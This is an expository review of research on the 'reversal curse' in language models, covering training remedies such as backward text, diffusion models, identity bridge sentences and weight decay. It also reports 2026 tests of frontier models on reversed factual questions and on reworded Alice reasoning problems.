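Researchers have found several ways to make language models answer reversed questions. To find out whether such a model has learned a general rule, they must also train it on some facts in both orders and others in only one, then ask it about the second group in reverse. Models trained in the ordinary left-to-right way have usually scored about zero on this test.

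A model can pass the test without inferring the reversed fact. Even if the text states a fact only as "A is B", the training method may make the model practise producing A from B, for example by running the sentence backwards. A strict test also rules out that practice, so inference is the only way to pass.

### Training on backward text

In 2023 Gwern suggested reversing half of the training text. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of this idea, training models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. Reversing a sentence word by word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so one version used a separate program to find the names and kept each name in its normal order. Another cut the text into segments of random length and reversed the order of the segments, but not the words inside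 them.

One of their tests used pairs of made-up names, in sentences like "a12 a64 has a feature b54 b42". The training text stated every pair in this direction and also stated half of them in reverse. The models scored as follows on the reversals left out of training.

| Training text | 2-word names | 3-word names | 5-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With word-by-word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
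| With names kept intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With random segments of up to 3 words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| With random segments of up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Half of the pairs illustrated the rule, but the ordinary model could not apply it to the rest. Golovneva and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is unlikely to solve the problem, but one toy task is limited evidence for that.

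The successful models did not need the rule either, because their training text included backward sentences such as "b54 b42 feature a has a12 a64", which trained them to produce the right answer after the item in the question. They still had to apply the link learned from backward text to normal text, and for longer names this worked only if the names were kept intact.

The method also worked on the invented celebrities from the first reversal experiment. With random segments, the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on reversed questions rose from 0 to 99 per cent for name-first facts and from 4 to 70 per cent for description-first facts. When the researchers kept only the names intact, accuracy on description-first facts rose no higher than 6 per cent, because the model had been trained on descriptions with their words in the wrong order.

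On Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the improvement closely matched what the model had practised. Training on reversed biographies with names kept intact raised accuracy at giving a person's full name from 0 to 99 per cent when the question supplied all six details, but accuracy stayed at 0 when it supplied only the date of birth. The name comes after all the details in a reversed biography, so the model practises producing it from the full set and never from one detail alone.

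Golovneva and colleagues also tried the method in pre-training, where models acquire most of their knowledge. They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens of text in both directions, mostly using word-by-word reversal, then gave it the names of celebrities' parents and asked it to name their celebrity children. Given ten attempts per question, it succeeded 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.9 per cent for a model trained with the same amount of computation on two trillion tokens of ordinary text. On nine standard tests, the model trained in both directions averaged 47.6 per cent, slightly below the other model's 49.4 per cent but no worse than a model trained on the same trillion tokens in one direction.

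### Inferences that the model writes itself

Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used that ability to produce training text. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash each training sentence in a prompt, asked what followed from it, and added the answers to the finetuning set. One of the worked examples in the prompt turned "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips", which steered the model towards reversals. Another prompt contained the whole dataset and asked what followed from one document, given the others.

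The test on invented celebrities compared the probability the model gave the right name with those it gave three wrong ones. After ordinary finetuning, accuracy was near zero, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because the model always gave higher probability to names it had been trained to write. When its own inferences were added to the finetuning data, it was nearly always right. It did about as well without finetuning when the whole dataset was in the prompt.

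Another of their datasets describes 110 categories of animals and objects in nonsense words, with many connected facts about each. Ordinary finetuning on it did somewhat better than chance on reversed questions. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the connected facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the fact about wings may help it recall that an eagle is a bird. Tests that use isolated facts about invented celebrities may therefore make the curse look worse than it is for well-connected knowledge. Even on this dataset, though, training on the model's own inferences improved the scores a great deal.

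The method fails the strict test because the final training text states the facts in reverse, although the model derived those reversed facts itself.

### Filling in words in any order

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* proposed in November 2023 that a model trained to fill in blanks from the text on both sides might escape the problem. Nie, Zhu and colleagues built such a model on a larger scale in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025). Their diffusion language model, LLaDA, has 8 billion weights and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. They hid a random share of each text and trained the model to fill the gaps, the objective that had worked best for Kitouni and colleagues. To write an answer, LLaDA starts with only gaps, fills them all, hides some of its guesses again, and repeats.

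They tested it on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, without any finetuning on the poems.

| Model | Next line correct | Preceding line correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

Nie and colleagues conclude that LLaDA overcomes the reversal curse. The gap between the two directions nearly disappears, but mostly because LLaDA is much worse than Qwen at giving the next line of a poem. Its lead over Qwen on preceding lines is about 22 pairs out of 496, which could be chance. LLaDA was also trained to recover earlier words from later ones throughout its pre-training, so the poems don't test whether it can infer a direction it wasn't trained on.

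In a better-controlled comparison, Jeon and colleagues finetuned two diffusion models and three left-to-right models on facts stated in one order, then asked for them in reverse. Some facts were about parents and children, and others came from T-REx, a more varied collection. The table gives accuracy on the reversed questions.

| Order in finetuning | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
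|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 48.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Child, then parent | 43.7% | 54.0% | 6.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| T-REx | 81.5% | 35.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The parents and children are real people, so the models' training data may already have included some of these facts in the other order. That might explain some of Llama's correct answers, but it hardly explains why both diffusion models did so much better than the other models. Dream, which its developers converted from a left-to-right model, was less consistent than LLaDA.

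During this finetuning, a diffusion model practises filling the gap in "[gap] is B". The reversed question puts the gap on the other side, as in "B is [gap]". Jeon and colleagues explain how practice on one can help with the other in a network with a single layer. When B stands at position *j* and the gap at position *i*, B adds

α_ij · Y_AB

to the score for filling the gap with A. Y_AB is how strongly B suggests A, and it is the same wherever B stands. α_ij is the share of attention that the gap gives to B, and it does depend on position. Suppose that in training the share is 0.5 and the model gives A a probability of 0.25. One training step of size 1 then raises Y_AB by 0.5 × (1 − 0.25), or 0.375. If the gap in the reversed question gives B a share of 0.4, the score for A there rises by 0.15, though the model has not trained on that question. Left-to-right training on "A is B" raises Y_BA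 instead, which is no use for finding A.

This explanation depends on how the network represents position, so Jeon and colleagues compared different ways of doing so. In sequences of ten pieces, accuracy in the reverse direction was 11.5 per cent when they mixed position into the information that B passes on, which makes Y_AB depend on B's position. It was 43.1 per cent with LLaDA's method, which rotates vectors to mark relative position, and 99.8 per cent with a method that only adjusts the attention score up or down according to distance. A left-to-right model scored 0 per cent.

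So a diffusion model does more than repeat what it was trained on. But Jeon and colleagues say their theory does not show how a model learns what the inverse of a relation means, or when it should not reverse a statement.

### The Identity Bridge

As the previous section described, Ma and colleagues got a left-to-right model to answer about half of its reversed questions correctly without training it on reversed facts. For an invented couple, Alice and Bob, their full recipe consists of these statements, written as questions and answers:

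- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (six copies).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The test question asks for the wife of Bob. With the recipe, the model learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both have the name Bob, and that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. Because the two share a name, the model extends the second fact to Bob. Ma and colleagues compare this to learning that one person lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, then expecting another person who lives in Japan to speak Japanese too.

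Their proof concerns a one-layer transformer that always pays equal attention to the name and the relation. Write *z_s* for the vector of the name, *z_r* for the vector of the relation, and *W* for the matrix that training adjusts. The scores for all possible answers are then

½ *W* (*z_s* + *z_r*).

The vector for "wife of" is the negative of the vector for "husband of", and the vector for "name of" is zero, because going from wife to husband and back leads to the same person. With these vectors, gradient descent's preference for a small nuclear norm, described in the previous section, determines the outcome. If the training set contains only "husband of" facts, the model gives every woman the same score when asked for Bob's wife. Adding "Alice is Alice" and "Bob is Bob" to the training set gives Alice the highest score.

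The theorem covers these plain identity sentences, but they failed in the Llama model. In the one-layer network they are equivalent to the wording that worked, so the proof leaves out something that matters in a real model. Success also depended on weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step and so favours matrices with a small nuclear norm. Accuracy was 12 per cent with a weight decay of 0.15, 55 per cent with 0.30, and 33 per cent with 0.45.

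The Identity Bridge passes the strict test in the sense that the model never practises producing Alice's name from Bob's. However, whoever writes the bridge sentence "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" has already applied the rule that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", and must apply it again for each couple. The model only needs to recognise that Alice's husband is Bob. Every couple in the experiment had its own bridge sentences, so the results do not show whether a model that has learned from some couples could reverse a marriage that has no bridge sentences.

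### One vector for each person

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* hypothesizes that a transformer represents a person differently when reading the name and when about to write it. Wang and Sun therefore built networks that avoid the mismatch. A recognition module turns each name into a vector, and another module predicts the answer's vector from those of the person and the relation in the question. Training moves the prediction towards the right name's vector and away from the vectors of other names in the batch. This is a joint-embedding design, an idea of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Because the recognition module handles names in both roles, Tom Cruise has the same vector as the subject of a question and as the answer.

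The networks learned facts about 50,000 made-up people in both directions and facts about 30,000 others in only one. Ordinary transformers got none of the missing directions right. The joint-embedding networks did far better, though their accuracy fell as Wang and Sun added layers or let more people share a first or last name. When each part of a name belonged to 20 people, accuracy in the deeper networks could drop almost to zero. This fits Wang and Sun's other hypothesis, that learning about one person disturbs what a network has stored about people with similar names.

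To reduce the interference, they replaced part of the recognition module with a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units respond to any one name. This change improved generalization a lot. Widening the network helped only a little, even though a widened module had about as many weights as the memory layer, so extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement. Adding a memory layer to an ordinary transformer did not help.

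Wang and Sun admit that they built much of the solution in by hand. They had to specify where the names were in the input. The memory layer relies on each name belonging to exactly one person, so it would hinder learning wherever one thing has two names. The network also selects its answer from a set of known vectors and does not have to write out a name.

They do give an example of how the ability might be useful. A network that has learned "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z" must reverse the last statement to find the value of Z. On problems that chained such steps together, with up to about 6,500 facts each, their network used facts stored in its weights and did better than OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were given all the facts in the prompt. The problems were artificial, but this is the kind of useful work Gwern had asked critics to point to.

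### An ordinary transformer that learned the rule

A redesign may not be necessary. Kim and colleagues trained an ordinary left-to-right transformer with 206 million weights on 1,000 invented families of ten people. For half of the families, the training text included all eight relations, such as husband and sister. For the other half, it left out who anyone's father or mother was. The model could still infer these missing facts from the other relations. For example, if Julian's son is Cory, and Julian is someone's husband, then Cory's father is Julian.

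They trained 27 models with different amounts of weight decay. All of them learned the training facts perfectly, but none of those with a weight decay below 1 could reliably name the missing parents. With stronger decay, some runs failed and others were right almost every time. LLaDA's developers, by comparison, used a weight decay of 0.1. The effect is consistent with the theory behind the Identity Bridge, in which smaller matrices favour the reversed fact.

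In the successful runs, the models were never trained to produce the missing parents from their children, and those families had no bridge sentences. This is the clearest evidence that left-to-right training can produce a rule and not just a list of facts. But the data set is small and regular. Everyone in a family shares a middle and last name, so the model only has to find the right first name, and guessing a father from the family at random would be right about a third of the time. This can't explain the near-perfect scores, but it makes the task easier than naming a stranger. It is also unclear why runs with the same settings had such different results.

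### Do the other cures avoid the problem?

Wang and Sun object that reversed text and gap-filling "side-step" the fundamental problem, because the model still does not store the two directions as one piece of knowledge. A commenter had earlier made much the same point about Gwern's proposal. On this view, the cures provide little evidence about generalization.

The reply is that a change to training that takes little extra computation removes the failure, so the failure can't reflect a deep limit of neural networks. People may need practice in both directions too, as Evans guessed about students of Spanish. The amount of extra computation depends on the method. Backward text can go into an ordinary training run, but an earlier study by members of the LLaDA team found that diffusion models needed 16 times as much computation as autoregressive models to predict text equally well. Nie and colleagues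 reply that prediction is only an indirect guide to performance on actual tasks, and that the two kinds of model are not directly comparable on it because diffusion training optimizes only a bound on the probability of the text.

Lampinen's method is the best support for the reply. Lampinen and colleagues compare it to what the psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls "learning by thinking", in which someone gains knowledge by working through what they already know. The training text already implied the reversed fact, and computation made it available. A system that routinely does this applies a general rule, but it does so while writing its training text, and the weights only store the result.

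Coda-Forno and colleagues examined what models store in their weights when trained by gap-filling. They trained models on most facts in both directions and on the test facts in only one. Two versions of gap-filling reached 100 and 99.5 per cent on the missing direction for simple symbolic facts, but 60.2 and 16.7 per cent for comparisons between nonsense things. As the previous section described, success disappeared when training never hid the source, the item that a reversed question asks for, so the model needs practice at predicting it.

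Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the network's internal state just before answering a forward question with its state just before answering the reverse. The two states were not unusually similar, as they should have been if the model stored one fact for both purposes. A simple classifier also could not reliably identify the step from a fact to its reverse. In the left-to-right model, this step looked like a step to an unrelated fact, and in the other model, like a step to another fact about the same source. The researchers conclude that the models seem to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. They add that their classifier could only detect linear relationships, so a more complicated link between the entries remains possible.

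Two further tests make the result harder to interpret. For a fact such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the researchers gave the models the false beginning "glon are more dangerous than". The models never answered "femp", so they had learned to use the source only when the relation called for it, not just that the two words go together. Coda-Forno and colleagues concede that this could be called generalization, however the models store the facts. In the other test, training never hid the second item of a fact, and the gap-filling model then could not produce that item even in the original order. Part of the failure without practice may therefore occur because a model cannot write what it has never had to predict, whatever the order.

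Gemini applied a rule when it wrote out its inferences, and finetuning may well have stored the results as separate entries, so finding separate entries doesn't settle the dispute. A better test of whether a model has learned a rule is how it handles facts whose reverse it has never practised, and the remedies differ on that test.

| Remedy | Largest model tried | Practises producing A from B? | Extra text needed for each fact |
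|---|---|---|---|
| Backward text | 7 billion weights | Yes | A backward copy |
| The model's own inferences | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | Sentences the model writes |
| Gap-filling and diffusion | 8 billion weights | Yes, in the original word order | None |
| Identity Bridge | 1 billion weights | No | Bridge sentences |
| Joint embedding with memory layers | Small networks trained from scratch | No | None |
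| Strong weight decay | 206 million weights | No | None |

Only joint embedding and strong weight decay pass the strict test without extra sentences for each fact. Both did so in artificial worlds, where a large share of what the network learned illustrated the rule. The remedies that work on larger models either train them on the reversed link or supply part of the inference in writing. The objection is right about most of the cures, but wrong if it means that a transformer cannot learn the rule. Whether a large model could learn it from ordinary text is still open. One test would be to pre-train such a model with strong weight decay or shared vectors, finetune it on Berglund and colleagues' name-first facts alone, and ask it who composed "Abyssal Melodies".

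## Whether frontier models still fail reversed questions

The flat curve reported in 2023 went no further than GPT-3, and the two questions used to test GPT-4 on celebrities' parents differed in more than their order. In February 2026, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion in Israel published a much larger test of 13 Google and OpenAI models, up to Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten tasks about each written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model did every task eight times with thinking and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million answers.

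### Encoding, recall and recognition

The title refers to two reasons a model may get a fact wrong. It may never have stored the fact (an empty shelf), or it may have stored it but be unable to produce it (lost keys). Both count as the same error in an ordinary accuracy score. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of commercial models, so Calderon and colleagues tell the two apart by how much help a model needs.

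Whether a question is forward or reversed depends on the order in which the source article mentions the two things it links. If an article mentions the band Oasis and then the Boardwalk club, where the band played its first gig, the forward question is "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" and the reversed question is "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"

To test whether a model has encoded a fact, the researchers have it continue the article's text, which averages about 116 words and is cut off just before the answer. In a second version, they replace the last sentence with a question. They count the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either version are right. They allow no thinking here, because a model could otherwise work the answer out from other facts.

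To test recall, models answer four plain questions about each fact without seeing the passage. Two questions are forward and two are reversed, and each pair has one question close to the article's wording and one in everyday words. A model counts as recalling an encoded fact if it answers all four correctly more than half of the time.

Recognition means picking the answer from four options. One reversed question is which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and the options are Love and Money (the right answer), Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Each of the four questions has a multiple-choice version, bringing the total to ten tasks.

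Reversed questions about real facts often have several right answers, which was a weakness of the questions about celebrities' parents. The researchers added details to rule out other answers. For example, many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so they asked which film *directed by Paola Cortellesi* premiered there. They also checked the questions against web searches and dropped a fact if any of its questions failed the check.

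### The gap between forward and reversed questions

The best models still do worse on reversed questions about facts they have encoded. The table counts a fact as correct in a given direction only if the model answers both wordings of the question correctly.

| Model | Forward, no thinking | Reversed, no thinking | Gap | Gap with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 74% | 9 points | about 2 points |
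| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 81% | 6 points | about 2 points |

When answering without thinking, all 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reversed questions. This failure is much milder than in 2023, when models scored near zero on reversed questions about invented facts.

The comparison slightly favours forward questions, because the tests for encoding have the same answers as the forward questions. But the gap is about as large across all the facts. The researchers' breakdown of errors implies that GPT-5 got about 79 per cent of them right in the forward direction and 71 per cent in reverse. The gap also remained when the researchers compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people.

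Gemini 3 Pro's recall depended more on how rare a fact was than on the direction of the question. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6 per cent of encoded facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages but 63.3 per cent from the least visited fifth, although it had encoded almost as many of the rare facts. This bears on Evans's argument that scientific research depends on facts that few texts contain.

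The disadvantage of reversed questions disappeared in multiple choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

### Larger models store more and also recall more

Google's Gemma 3 models come in four sizes, so we can see what changes with scale. The first two columns and the last give percentages of all facts.

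| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Share of encoded facts recalled without thinking | Encoded but not recalled, even with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 24% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 37% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 47% | 31.6% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve what it can recall. The last column supports this, since recall failures stay common while encoding failures fall from 85 to 23 per cent. But the larger models had stored many more facts that they could fail to recall. The share of stored facts they recalled without thinking rose about eightfold, so recall in this family also improved with scale, though it was still poor in the largest model.

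Reversed questions followed the same trend. Based on the breakdown of errors, the share of facts for which a model answered the reversed questions correctly without thinking rose from about 6 per cent for the smallest Gemma model to about 51 per cent for the largest. The share for forward questions rose from about 7 to 56 per cent. On the invented facts of 2023, accuracy did not rise with model size. A likely reason for the difference is that the training text states many real facts in both orders, and larger models learn more of them both ways.

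Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.2 encoded 92.1 per cent of the facts and recalled 56.6 per cent without thinking, compared with 95.3 and 61.6 per cent for the older GPT-5.

### Recognising an answer by looking it up forwards

In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for Google Research, Calderon and Yona (2026) write that "the reversal curse is a recall problem". They argue that a model with no link from B back to A should do badly on reversed questions in any format. Because the models recognise the right answer among four options, Calderon and Yona conclude that the models must have the knowledge and only fail to recall it.

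Part of this conclusion follows from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it can complete the passage in its original order, so the test covers only the forward direction. By that standard, the largest GPT-3 model in the 2023 experiment had encoded most of its description-first facts, because it completed nearly all the forward prompts. Its failure on the reversed questions would count as a failure of recall. For the name-first facts, however, Berglund and colleagues also compared probabilities and found no sign that the models had learned anything about the reversed direction.

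Recognition is better evidence, but a model can recognise an answer without having learned the reversed link. Given four bands, it can recall in the forward direction who formed each one, then pick the one formed by Bobby Paterson. Lin and colleagues' Llama 3 model apparently did this with invented celebrities, since it recognised most of the names even though its finetuning data never stated the facts in reverse.

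Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, measured how much more a model's forward knowledge can contribute. They used real parents and children from the public database Wikidata and four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. These models rarely named a true child when they had to continue a phrase like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's child is". The researchers then drew up lists of 64 names that included the right one and scored every name in two ways. The reversed score is the probability of the child's name after the parent's, and the forward score is the probability of the parent's name after the child's. Bayes' rule connects them:

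P(child | parent) / P(child) = P(parent | child) / P(parent).

P(parent) is the same for every name on the list, so if a model's probabilities were consistent, the two scores would rank the names in the same order once the reversed score is corrected for how common each child's name is.

The name with the best forward score was a true child for 87.9 per cent of 512 parents, compared with 73.4 per cent for the corrected reversed score. When the wrong options were similar-looking names, the figures were 71.3 and 55.9 per cent. In a shorter list of candidates for the child of the Mexican actress Susana Dosamantes, the uncorrected reversed score ranked the actor Diego Luna first, whose name is more common in text. The corrected score ranked another actor, Odiseo Bichir, first. Only the forward score ranked her daughter, the singer Paulina Rubio, first.

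Seo and Lim's scores show that forward knowledge is enough for good recognition and works better than reversed knowledge. They calculated the scores from outside the model, so the result does not prove that a model makes the same checks internally when it answers a multiple-choice question. Still, 73.4 per cent is far above the 1.6 per cent expected from guessing. Shared surnames may explain some of that, but the models had probably learned something about the reversed direction too. So for real, well-documented families, the claim that the link exists but is hard to use may be partly right.

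Which sentence order worked better also depended on who was famous. Most of the facts concerned children with their own Wikipedia articles. When the researchers collected 1,024 facts about famous parents whose children had no article, models did better on sentences that started with the parent instead. The researchers suggest that texts about a famous person usually make that person the subject of the sentence. This fits the explanation that a model's recall of a fact depends on the order in which its training text states it.

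### Finding Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son

Thinking before answering gives a model another way to handle reversed questions. Suppose a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't go directly from her name to his. Asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it can list famous actors and recall each one's mother: Janet Frager for Tom Hanks, Jane Hillhouse for Brad Pitt, and Mary Lee Pfeiffer for Tom Cruise. Each step goes in the forward direction, from child to mother. The fact about Cruise is then in the model's context, and even the smallest GPT-3 model could reverse facts in its context almost without error. The model can therefore answer correctly although its weights may still hold the fact in only one direction.

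This method needs a list short enough to go through, and each forward step has to be right. The question doesn't mention acting, so the model has to guess that the son is a film star, and it would have little chance with an obscure person.

Models sometimes seem to work this way. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied what three reasoning models write before they answer simple factual questions. The models tended to list possible answers, mention related facts or describe how they would search for the information, and they rarely derived anything step by step.

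But thinking helps even when it has no content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent on one set of 1,000 questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. Real thinking reached about 28 and 57 per cent. The repeated sentence contains no candidate answers, so it must have helped by giving the model more computation before it answered. Real thinking had a clearer advantage when the model had many attempts at each question.

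Related facts help as well. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that identified the tenth king, put the remaining facts in the prompt and switched thinking off, and the model still answered correctly. The danger is that some of these facts may be false. On the first set of questions, 41.4 per cent of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was true, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. (Part of that difference arises because harder questions produce more errors of both kinds.)

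Calderon and colleagues believe that thinking mainly makes stored facts easier to recall. The reasoning models became more consistent, more often giving the right answer in nearly all of their eight attempts. This should not have happened if thinking only made their answers more varied, and so more likely to include a right one. The researchers also doubt that the models infer the answer from other facts, because inference should also work for facts the models have not encoded. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that reasoning models could not recall directly, but less than 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. The researchers add that complex inference is unnecessary because each question asks for a single fact. They admit that the difference between encoded and other facts doesn't rule out inference, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related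 facts from which it could work out the answer.

The researchers' evidence fits forward checking about as well as it fits easier recall. Forward checking is a form of inference, but it depends on the fact in question. A model that has not encoded who Tom Cruise's mother is cannot find her son by going through a list of actors, so checking should help far more with encoded facts. Checking can also make answers more consistent, because a model that finds the match will usually give the same answer each time.

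GPT-5's scores are weak evidence that thinking helps by making facts easier to recall. Without thinking, it failed on about 17 per cent of encoded facts in the forward direction and 26 per cent in reverse. Thinking eliminated roughly seven in ten of these failures in each direction, a reduction of 12 and 19 points respectively. Forward questions don't require searching through candidates, so if thinking helped mainly by listing them, it should have fixed a larger share of the reversed failures. These are rounded figures for one model. A better test would replace the thinking with filler text on reversed questions alone, because if the gap still closed, listing candidates could not be the cause.

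On either account, the gap narrowed because the models used extra computation when answering. Leading models could recall 10 to 20 per cent of the facts only by thinking. Thinking did not narrow the gap for the Gemma 3 models, which were prompted to reason but had no special training for it.

### The strict test on newer models

These results don't repeat the controlled experiment of 2023. A fact that appears in one order in a Wikipedia article may appear in the reverse order elsewhere in the training text. A page about the Boardwalk, for example, may well mention the club before Oasis. A model that answers the reversed question could have learned the answer from such a page, without inferring anything. The 2023 experiment ruled this out by using invented facts.

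Newer models still fail reversed questions about facts they learned in finetuning. Coda-Forno and colleagues finetuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, a 2025 model, on the invented celebrities from the first reversal experiment. After ordinary left-to-right training, its accuracy on reversed questions was near zero on this dataset and their others. Ma and colleagues saw the same failure in Llama 3.2, Lampinen and colleagues in Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Jeon and colleagues in Qwen 3.5, when they tried ordinary finetuning for comparison.

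Seo and Lim ran a related test in October 2026. They finetuned models on thousands of real facts that named the child first, then asked the models for the child. A left-to-right model with 8 billion weights named a true child 2.0 per cent of the time, even though pre-training could have taught it some of these answers. Two remedies that had worked elsewhere also failed. The same model scored 1.3 per cent with bridge sentences, and a diffusion model trained to fill random gaps scored 1.8 per cent. Seo and Lim don't explain why. The bridge sentences may have failed because real names are long, since Ma and colleagues had found that their method worked less well with longer names.

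Seo and Lim used the forward scores of their four larger models to choose a child for each parent, then trained a diffusion model with 0.6 billion weights on the resulting pairs. It named a true child for 78 per cent of the parents, so neither model size nor the difficulty of the names explains the earlier failures. But these were the same parents it was trained on, so it had memorized answers, and the result does not show that it could reverse a new fact.

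Of the models in these strict tests, only Gemini 1.5 Flash was a large commercial product, and it was not the most capable of its time. The newest frontier models in the Wikipedia test are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both from late 2025. People who ask such models about well-documented facts will rarely notice the reversal curse, particularly with thinking switched on. A company that finetunes a model on its own records will probably still see it if those records state each fact in only one order.

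## Whether frontier models still fail reworded simple problems

A model that fails a reversed question may lack a usable link in its weights, but the Alice problem's prompt contains everything the model needs, so a wrong answer there needs a different explanation. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) describe a robustness issue as a case where a model appears to do well at a task but becomes inconsistent after minor changes to it. The swings in GPT-4's results from one family to another are a clear example. Models have since become far better at mathematics, and researchers have looked for the same weakness using new versions of the Alice problem, school arithmetic, famous puzzles and everyday questions.

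### A published problem and an unpublished one

Nezhurina and colleagues made the Alice problem public in May 2024. In June, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved all four variations almost every time. It could also solve them when Alice's name was changed to Bob.

Nezhurina and colleagues then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a version of the problem that they had not published before the model came out. Alice has 3 sisters, her brother Bob has 6 brothers, and the model has to work out how many brothers Alice has. The answer is 7, counting Bob and his 6 brothers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly.

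The researchers suspected contamination but could not inspect Anthropic's training data, so they tested what contamination would do to Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights they could change. The model originally scored close to zero on the Alice problem. They finetuned it on examples generated from the Alice template, including the four test variations, mixed with ordinary instructions. It then solved most of the variations nearly every time and did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it still failed the version with both Alice and Bob.

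So contamination can give a model near-perfect scores on a problem, and remove most of the swings in its scores, even if the model still fails a closely related problem. A high score on a published problem is therefore weak evidence of generalization, however simple the problem is.

The experiment does not show that contamination explains Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results. The version with Alice and Bob may be harder. Claude 3 Opus, which came out in March 2024, too early to have learned from the published problem, got about half of the original questions right but also did badly on that version, so a model's score can drop from one version to the other without contamination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have genuinely improved. On a longer problem about Alice's cousins it was right nearly 40 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, though Nezhurina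 and colleagues warn that some of their other problems may have been in its training data too. A fairer test would start with two versions on which older models score equally well, and keep one of them secret until developers had trained the next model.

### Reasoning models and Alice's friends

When Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models, they left out the original problem and the version with Alice and Bob, since both were public by then. In one of the problems they used instead, Alice has 3 male friends and 6 female friends, all of these people are friends with each other, and none of them has any other friends. The model has to work out how many female friends one of Alice's male friends has. The answer is again 7, the 6 female friends plus Alice.

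The table compares average scores across six variations of this problem with scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying contest for the US mathematics olympiad. The distilled models are smaller models that DeepSeek finetuned on reasoning written by a larger one.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
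| DeepSeek-R1, distilled Llama 70B | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled Llama 8B | 41.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

The strangest result is the distilled model's 0.3 per cent in the last row. s1.1-32B has the same number of weights, also comes from a Qwen 2.5 model, and learned from only about a thousand examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, yet it did best, so size can't explain the difference. A model that guessed small numbers would score well above 0.3 per cent, so the distilled model probably misread the question in the same way nearly every time, which is a different fault from solving one variation and failing the next.

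DeepSeek-R1 and most of the other reasoning models showed strong swings, but their training had helped. Most reasoning models with about 32 billion weights averaged between 30 and 60 per cent across the friends problem and two harder ones, while the largest conventional models stayed below 20 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged more than 70 per cent with only weak swings, although the researchers could not rule out contamination for either.

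One of the harder problems still gave o1-preview some trouble. Alice has 3 male and 6 female colleagues, and Bob has 2 female colleagues and 1 male colleague. Everyone within each group works with each other. Matilda belongs to both groups, and nobody else does. How many female colleagues does she have? She has 7, counting Alice, the five other women in Alice's group, and one woman in Bob's. o1-preview's success rate ranged from below 60 to above 80 per cent when only the number of women in Alice's group changed. GPT-4's success rate varied much more on the original problem, which is considerably easier.

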